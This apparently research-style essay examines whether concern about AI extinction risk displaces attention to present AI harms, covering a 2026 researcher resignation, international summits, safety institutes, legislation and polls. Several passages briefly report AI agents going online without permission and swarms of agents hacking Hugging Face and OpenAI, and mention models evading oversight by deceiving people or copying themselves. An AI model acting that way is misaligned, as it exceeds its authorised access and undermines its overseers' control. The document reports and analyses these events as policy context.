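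Grunewald's policy evidence against crowding out was mainly the attention to present harms in President Biden's executive order, and bills in Congress about deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald considers this weak evidence of crowding out, because an international summit is a natural place to discuss global risks and the organisers had said that other forums were better suited to bias and misinformation.

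The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that climate change has drawn attention away from it. The share of deaths linked to air pollution has fallen over three decades, but it might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about the climate.

Grunewald concludes that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention or resources for current harms, but describes each strand of evidence as weak. This is a fair reading of 2023, but most of the evidence compares one period with another. Such comparisons can't show what would have happened without the warnings of extinction, because ChatGPT's popularity and the release of GPT-4 would have increased interest in almost every AI topic anyway. Interest in existential risk had also fallen back by the time Grunewald wrote, so the study can't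 show what would happen if it lasted longer.

Grunewald came to think the question was unimportant, because if people agreed on how large the risks were, they would have little reason to argue about distraction.

### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within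 a decade at more than 10%.

By 13 September, Coxon's thread had 169 million views. The blogger paddo (2026) calculates in *I Agree With Jacob* that this was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024, though Leike was far more senior. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he hadn't personally seen it compromise on safety to keep up with rivals.

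Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology" with effects comparable to the industrial revolution's, compared the resignation with hacks by AI agents earlier that year. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had gone online without permission. In OpenAI's case, swarms of agents had hacked the Hugging Face platform and OpenAI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say these hacks got orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon later received. They explain that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people, while the prospect of everyone dying is visceral. They add that the safety community was eager to talk to journalists once it had a newsworthy event. The public also learned, they say, that executives who feared extinction were still racing to build superintelligence.

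"Orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, and nobody seems to have published a count of news stories that would test it. The view counts compare one resignation with another, and X counts views of a post, not coverage by newspapers and broadcasters. The best indirect evidence is from the pollster David Shor, whose figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* show that AI's salience to voters rose as much in one week around the time of the resignation as in the whole previous year. That year included the hacks, so they probably raised it less than the resignation did, but claiming a hundredfold difference would be a guess.

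Other events also make the resignation's effect hard to isolate. Two days before it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. The chief executives of several AI companies then called for a slowdown too.

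Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the size of the gap, it isn't evidence of displacement. The hacks had already failed to attract much coverage weeks before Coxon resigned, so he can't have drawn attention away from them. He seems to have brought some back. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, a Russian review of the world's press from 14 September, quotes a Der Spiegel writer who would have dismissed such warnings as publicity six months earlier but changed his mind because of the hacks.

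The hacks are also hard to classify as only a near-term harm. Narayanan and Kapoor treat them as a grounded security problem, but people who fear extinction see agents that escape and coordinate as an early sign of what they fear. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the safety community was the most frustrated when the public ignored the hacks. Testing the distraction argument would require counting stories about discrimination, fraud and privacy before and after 8 September, and comparing the change with the same weeks in other years.

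The claim is compatible with Narayanan's change of mind about the distraction argument. He and Kapoor are describing which stories get wide attention, and a story can fail to get it without another story drawing that attention away.

### The critics' case and the replies

Several writers thought the September coverage was a distraction. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, in The Nation, argues that speculation about out-of-control AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its human masters. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to draw up lists of people to kill, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Another system tracked when they went home so that the army could bomb them there, usually at night with their families. A perfectly aligned AI would do nothing to prevent this if alignment means doing what its operators want.

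An article in Prospect criticises journalists' choice of whom to interview. On 9 September, the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Hinton called it "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only express astonishment. In the same article, Bender complains that journalists treat people from the industry as experts while ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, adds that basing regulations on a future fantasy would mean losing sight of where power lies now.

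Bender's complaint concerns airtime, which is scarce. A website can publish any number of articles, but a producer with time for one guest has to choose between Hinton and somebody who studies data workers. If producers chose Hinton every night for a month, critics would lose those appearances regardless of the total amount of AI coverage. Counting guests would be fairly easy and would test the distraction argument better than counting articles.

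Bode (2026) is harsher in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*. He says the technology industry persuaded the press to spend weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. His point about awareness misses the strongest version of the warning, since a system doesn't have to be aware to improve itself or hack a company.

Mowshowitz, who fears extinction from AI, disputes the charge that this was marketing. He says AI companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk, and that most of the people willing to take part in a series of interviews by the research group Palisade were former employees. A company running a scare campaign would want its staff to join in. Coxon also left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, although he still owned some in OpenAI. However, the subject was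 hardly forbidden, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, before publishing a plan to keep building AI.

This reply is about motives and barely addresses the complaint about attention, since sincere warnings can take up as much news time as cynical ones. The critics' evidence for that complaint is also thin, because none of these articles measures how much coverage present harms lost. The Nation and Prospect both used the resignation to write about other problems, including military targeting, job losses and data centres. Two magazine articles can't offset a month of broadcasts, but they are small examples of alarm about extinction leading to coverage of other problems.

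Breakthrough Journal argues that AI safety debates have neglected catastrophes that fall short of extinction, a complaint that doesn't fit the usual division between existential-risk and near-term work. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, though such a war would still kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. It also argues that fear of autonomous AI has diverted time and attention from how people might misuse AI. If this is right, talk of extinction may most hurt work on defending against bioweapons or attacks on power grids, which many safety researchers would consider part of their own field.

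### A broad or a narrow movement

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety community that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophe. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 high-level panels have made since the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor say cybersecurity is in a worse state because the profession doesn't even model catastrophic risks. They also worry about slow damage, such as news sites losing readers because chatbots answer people's questions.

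People can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's argument without believing in superintelligence, so safety campaigners can build either a broad movement or a narrow one. A broad movement would work on making society resilient to pandemics, cyberattacks and institutional decay, and could include people who consider extinction from AI a fantasy. A narrow movement would make superintelligence the reason to act and alignment the main remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the broad approach. They think AI amplifies existing risks, so they object to treating a problem such as bioterrorism as one for AI developers to solve through alignment.

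A broad movement would also have less internal competition, since better defences against hackers protect hospitals now and might slow down a dangerous AI later. But its members would still have to decide what comes first. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years won't be satisfied with vaccine factories and better-funded newspapers, and might reasonably fear that the broad programme would take up all the political effort while AI companies carried on developing it.

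There is some common ground in practice. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compare the "normal technology" view with that of AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They recommend transparency from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also want to prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring, which addresses the narrow movement's central fear.

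People worried about existential risk disagree about how far to broaden their appeal. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately excluded the public because researchers preferred long blog posts and private meetings with policymakers, and that it may now have to give up some control of its message. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, draws on climate activism to argue that campaigners shouldn't trust the industry or let it set the narrative. His view is close to what Bender and Prospect say.

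Others think the narrow message works. Mowshowitz credits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with persuading a member of Congress, before any of the events of 2026, that the danger was real. After the resignation, Soares found that lawmakers who had been hard to reach were dropping in on his meetings.

This seems to conflict with the message tests, in which extinction was the least persuasive theme. But those tests asked people to compare slogans, while Coxon's resignation was a news event with a protagonist, a personal sacrifice and a colleague who confirmed the story. Campaigners can't create such events at will. A movement that relied on extinction alone might attract enormous attention for a few weeks and then struggle to recruit anyone, while a broader one could talk about jobs and children's safety when there was no such news.

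### Salience and concern

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people in AI greatly overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the share who mention AI or technology at about half a percent. They add that many of those people are probably thinking of something mundane, such as a new data centre nearby.

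In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, under half a percent of respondents named "advancement of computers/technology" as the top problem in July 2026, and 1% did in both August and September. In September, 30% named the government and poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. The September survey began a week before Coxon resigned, so it probably missed part of the effect of his resignation. Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so the rise between July and August could be a few tenths of a percentage point.

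Polls that mention AI give very different results. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, a little above the environment and well above race and ethnicity. In Pew's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Shor instead asked voters what they thought AI was likely to do.

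| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Most important problem, in people's own words (Gallup, September) | 1% name computers or technology |
| Rank among voters' issues (Shor's figures in Mowshowitz) | 22nd of 39 |
| Very important to your vote (Pew Research Center, October) | 44% |
| Very concerned about AI's role in the economy (Pew Research Center, October) | 50% |
| AI at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival (Shor's figures in Mowshowitz) | 64% |
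| AI at least somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss within ten years (Shor's figures in Mowshowitz) | 80% |

The results are consistent because the first two rows measure salience and the last three measure concern and expectations. The 44% is somewhere in between, since respondents could call any number of issues very important.

Public concern has been growing for some time, including about harms other than extinction. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. In a separate survey, Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. If alarm about extinction were replacing worry about jobs, we would not expect both to be high, though these polls don't show how worried about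 jobs people would be without the alarm about extinction.

The simplest version of the distraction argument is less plausible for voters because AI is not a prominent issue for them. Suppose the 1% of Americans who name technology are evenly divided between concern about extinction and concern about near-term harms. If everyone concerned about near-term harms switched to extinction, the share concerned about extinction would rise by half a percentage point. Winning over one in 13 of the people who name inflation could raise it by a full point. Almost all the attention that either side could win currently goes to subjects other than AI, so both could gain much more from AI becoming a bigger issue than from taking each other's supporters.

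However, competition for politicians' attention could be stronger. When few voters rank an issue highly, officials hear about it mostly from lobbyists and organised campaigns, and the groups they meet can define the problem for them. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, and only 6% included AI or data centres. An office that spends one afternoon a month on AI may not have time to meet both Soares and a civil rights group.

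If public attention to AI keeps rising, the parties will have more reason to take positions on it. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, which leaves both parties room to do so. Data centre construction has had the clearest electoral effect so far, rather than extinction or discrimination. In October, 61% of registered voters told Pew that they disliked political leaders who support building data centres near them, and only 8% said they liked such leaders.

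## Laws, summits and government institutes

Ministers and legislators can spend only limited time on AI, so their choices are a good place to look for crowding out. Governments have held four international AI summits since November 2023. The first focused on catastrophic risks from the most capable systems. The fourth summit's final declaration mentioned neither those risks nor discrimination.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

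Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners protested in an open letter to him. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations with tens of millions of members (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They said that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks and that the companies building the systems were shaping the rules. They wanted ministers to discuss people fired by an algorithm or profiled by lenders according to their postcode. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, and didn't ask governments to ignore those risks.

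At least one critic spoke at Sunak's summit. In Kak (2023), *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, the head of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, warned leaders and executives that a handful of firms could entrench their dominance over the economy. But the plan that governments adopted did not cover this subject.

That plan is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the European Union (EU) and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to. They called fairness, bias and privacy critically important, but left them mostly to existing forums. For frontier risks (those from the most capable models), they promised a shared scientific understanding, new policies and an international research network. How much this set back near-term work depends on what the other forums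 did. The EU, for example, was about to agree on its AI Act, which regulates AI used in hiring and lending.

In Seoul in May 2024, governments gave equal prominence to safety, innovation and inclusivity. The ministers' statement, included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), was most precise about safety. It described severe risks from models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies to define when such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. Under inclusivity, they promised to share AI's benefits, teach people to use it and involve developing countries. But the Seoul texts don't mention bias or discrimination, which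 wider access to AI doesn't prevent.

France called the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told attendees that he was not there to talk about AI safety, as Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. The final statement contained much of the language that critics of the Bletchley summit had wanted. It called for rights-based AI and action on inequality, and set no thresholds for severe risk. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries signed it along with the EU and the African Union, but Britain refused, as did the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

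The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and two international organisations. They agreed on the value of affordable computing, economic growth, scientific research, skills and energy efficiency. Agreement was easier because the declaration contained so little to dispute. It doesn't use the words "safety", "bias" or "human rights", and, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out, it includes voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitments.

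| Summit | Work on catastrophic risk | Work on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | An agenda and a research network | Recognition, but mostly left to other forums |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Descriptions of severe risk and a plan for thresholds | Promises to share AI's benefits |
| Paris, February 2025 | No thresholds | Language on rights and inequality, without American or British support |
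| New Delhi, February 2026 | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | Voluntary guidance on retraining workers |

When governments lost interest in catastrophic risk, present harms gained a little attention at the Paris summit, but by New Delhi most of the agenda was about growth, skills and access to computing. If catastrophic risk had been keeping present harms off the agenda, they should have gained more. This suggests that paying less attention to catastrophic risk doesn't automatically lead governments to pay more attention to present harms. The evidence is imperfect, because each host chose its own theme and India would probably have emphasised access for developing countries anyway.

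The word "safe" has since returned in the priorities for the fifth summit, due in June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a Swiss government announcement, lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

### From safety institutes to security institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study dangers such as AI-designed weapons and loss of control over a superintelligence. Meyer (2025) reports that it also focused partly on misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth,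 said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had been doing little research on bias, so the change did little to reduce it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was more worried about what would replace it. In *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he told The Independent that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through its AI institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

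Kyle (2025) answered ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. The institute therefore remained concerned with loss of control but not with bias, which makes this one of the best examples for people who believe the distraction argument.

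However, the government also gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse, starting with AI-made images of child sexual abuse but also including fraud. Work on these two near-term harms gained from the change. The government seems to have chosen problems because they resembled crime or threats to national security, whether they were happening now or might happen later.

Kyle's assurance about bias also depended on his department, which no longer exists. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* describes how a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it on his first day in July 2026. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and whatever remained of the department's work on bias presumably went to the new ministry for business, innovation, science and trade. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise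 them at random, which is the same complaint about lost continuity, applied to the civil service. In October the institute gained another £120 million in a package that ministers justified by citing cyber and biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department's published remit for the centre includes testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess foreign AI systems,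 guard against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad and help the United States dominate international standards. The remit includes neither bias nor loss of control, although testers could presumably study loss of control as a security problem.

By March 2026 the centre's focus areas were American AI adoption at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries, according to a presentation by its parent agency, NIST (2026). In September President Trump ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its remit, as given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is otherwise almost word for word the same as in 2025.

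The centre has been neglected despite its security remit. In April it hired and dismissed a director within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could give the centre more influence, but critics fear it will make the centre's findings easier to suppress.

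National competition can also hinder research on catastrophic risk. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In September the British institute disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister later said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume such arrangements are permanent.

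Both agendas have therefore lost ground to security and competitiveness, but near-term harms have lost more. A researcher worried about AI causing a pandemic can present the work as national security research without changing it much, but a researcher studying biased hiring software can't. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the British change for a different reason. It saw the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign of greater government interest in military uses of frontier AI, which carry serious risks of their own.

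In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, credits safety advocates' meetings with Sunak for the creation of the British institute. If he is right, the institute's early work on bias existed partly because of alarm about catastrophe, which is awkward for critics of existential-risk work. The removal of the bias work in 2025 would then have taken away something that near-term researchers might not otherwise have had.

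The word "safety" is still used in some places. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, which agreed in May 2026 to share research with Britain's. But the international network that includes the British institute now has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name. It is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

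### Present harms and frontier risk in 2026

In the second half of 2026, governments acted on both kinds of risk. The EU banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The AI Act amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, lending and education. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

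The amendment made one present harm illegal but delayed protection against another. The Commission had proposed the delay as part of a package to simplify rules for business, and because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, so fear of extinction doesn't explain it. Under the same law, duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including managing "systemic" risks, had already begun to apply in August 2025. A critic could fairly say that European legislators were more willing to delay protection against biased hiring than protection against frontier risk.

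In the United States, Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight more states followed in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

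The federal government concentrated on the most advanced models. An executive order in June asked for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine top models for up to 30 days before release. Within weeks, the government had asked OpenAI to limit a release and had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that these measures amount to licensing, although the order stated that it did not require it.

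Then, three weeks after the resignation that set off the September alarm, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
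- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The steps are voluntary for now, though Trump called them morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. None of the four layers mentions discrimination, children or jobs.

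| Action in 2026 | Risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Frontier models | Voluntary framework |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Frontier models | Binding, lifted within weeks |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Harm to users, especially children | For courts to decide |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | Unfair decisions in hiring, lending and other areas | Postpones binding duties |
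| White House accord | Frontier models | Voluntary |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Sexual images made without consent | Binding |

These actions show that a government's alarm about frontier AI does not stop everyone else from acting on present harms. The states sued in October, when alarm about extinction was high. But we can't conclude that the alarm caused their suits, because Florida had sued before the alarm began and attorneys general often follow one another's cases.

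A more basic problem with using the list to test for displacement is that different people made the decisions. A state attorney general, the White House and the European Parliament work to separate timetables. Displacement would be more likely inside a single institution, for example if the White House staff who negotiated the accord had put aside a privacy plan to do so. No such plan has come to light. The Trump administration had shown little interest in regulating discrimination by AI before September, so there may have been nothing to displace.

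### Company frameworks and state laws

Many of the largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or stop. Companies promised these frameworks at the Seoul summit, and the frameworks cover dangers much like the severe risks that ministers described there. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so if a company found that its model was much less accurate for Black users than for white ones, its framework would usually not require it to act.

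Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review models that pose this risk. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Both companies sell mainly to businesses, which may worry more about discrimination lawsuits than about losing control of a superintelligence.

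Silva and Oduro think the omission also affects research, because the frameworks determine which evaluations companies build, and those evaluations then influence what researchers can fund and publish. Frontier risk could plausibly crowd out near-term work this way without anyone cutting a grant. But ethics research kept growing in their own paper counts, so any such effect has probably been modest so far.

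A company can include discrimination in its framework, as NVIDIA has done. One defence of frameworks that leave it out is that thresholds suit some dangers better than others. A model either can or can't guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a company can test for that before release. Discrimination doesn't come from a single capability, and depends on who uses the model and for what. Regular audits may be a better remedy for it, but only if their findings can trigger action.

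California and New York have written a similar division into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. Software that wrongly rejected a million job applicants could cost them billions in wages without meeting this definition. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or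 a model's own criminal conduct. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Other laws fill part of the gap. California's civil rights regulations have applied to automated hiring tools since October 2025, and New York City requires an annual bias audit of such tools. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. These rules mostly apply to particular uses of AI, and the hiring rules apply chiefly to employers. The developer of a general-purpose model can comply with a frontier law without knowing how fairly employers use the model.

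California's 2025 session is a better test of displacement than the list of actions in 2026, because the same legislators and governor dealt with both kinds of risk. They enacted the frontier law and the chatbot law within weeks of each other. Newsom vetoed a bill against one of the harms in the letter to Sunak, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that its requirements on businesses were unfocused. A year earlier he had vetoed a catastrophic-risk bill that was stricter than the frontier law. Both kinds of rule seem to have been more likely to fail when they were expensive for business than when legislators were busy with the other kind.

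### Do shared lists include both agendas?

Researchers put both kinds of risk on one list more easily than governments do. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the machine-learning ethics team that Twitter closed. In its chapter on assessing risk, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls for studies of AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy as well as research on loss of control.

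Song and colleagues, however, restrict the list to technical research, which excludes policy work, and concentrate on general-purpose AI. The list largely leaves out simple programs that score tenants or predict crime, although these were among the main complaints in the letter to Sunak. It also doesn't weigh its topics against each other. Everyone can sign a list that includes both privacy and loss of control, but it doesn't help a funder who can pay for work on only one of them.

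The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, shows how a shared list can narrow. Yoshua Bengio leads it, and a large panel of experts reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For the second edition, in February 2026, the writers concentrated on "emerging" risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They organised it around eight:

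- criminal and abusive use of AI-generated content;
- influence and manipulation;
- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- unreliable systems;
- loss of control;
- effects on the labour market;
- threats to human autonomy.

Half of these are already harming people to some degree, so the report still covers both agendas. But bias and privacy no longer have their own sections. This is one of the few cases where a deliberate focus on the frontier took space from established near-term subjects in the same publication. The effect on those subjects is probably small, because an expert on bias can publish in many other places. But a minister who reads only one report on AI will now learn less about discrimination.

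### Working on policy when governments lose interest

Whittlestone and Leicht both wrote in response to the change of mood around the Paris summit and wanted governments to take AI safety seriously again, but their advice is partly incompatible.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes that advocates do three things at once. They can try to raise political interest with better arguments. They can also treat interest as fixed and look for policies that serve other goals too, such as using AI to develop vaccines, improving the government's ability to monitor AI, or preparing for attacks on power grids. Finally, they can draft laws that have no chance of passing today, so that the drafts are ready if an incident changes politicians' minds. Whittlestone insists that policies presented as serving other goals must genuinely do so, and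 not use those goals as a pretext for safety measures.

Leicht thinks the old approach has stopped working. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. Now they think they understand it, and they check which side each expert took in earlier fights. Safety advocates also lacked voters who ranked the issue highly, a party that had adopted it, and policies modest enough to pass quietly with support from both parties. Leicht warns against renaming safety as security without changing any of the demands, because politicians will notice. Leicht also warns against accepting easy victories that damage the movement's reputation, for example by backing broad state AI bills or joining campaigns against job losses and data centres.

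The second warning matters for the dispute about crowding out. Alliances over jobs are one way that work on existential risk could help people concerned with near-term harms, but Leicht advises against them because they would tie safety to unpopular causes. Whittlestone's approach leaves more room for such alliances if both sides really want the policy.

Events since then have fit Whittlestone's view better. The incidents of summer 2026 and the September alarm were the kind of opening that Whittlestone had told advocates to prepare for, and within weeks the accord included outside auditing, which safety researchers had long proposed. Britain's institute also kept its interest in loss of control after it was renamed, and later received more money, which suggests that a new name can protect an agenda. Leicht might reply that the accord is voluntary, and that the American centre, renamed twice,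 has no permanent director and little money.

Whittlestone's and Leicht's recommendations also imply different amounts of turnover in priorities. Whittlestone's third suggestion requires someone to keep working on a proposal for years while nobody in government wants it, which is hard to explain to a funder who expects results. Leicht asks advocates to decide which of their 2023 demands they would give up. If advocates had followed that advice in early 2025 and dropped outside audits as too costly for industry, they would have had less to offer eighteen months later, when six companies agreed to such audits.

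## Histories of research programmes and organisations

Research organisations, like policy advocates, have to choose between persisting and moving on. The reasons they give for moving on help show whether the cause was new evidence, a loss of money, or a change of leadership or fashion. The six histories below aren't a fair sample, because people write about programmes that ended suddenly or transformed the field, and seldom about a group that spent six years on one question and published steadily. Famous cases therefore make turnover look more dramatic than it usually is.

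### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. MIRI became the main organisation researching agent foundations and has changed direction three times since 2013.

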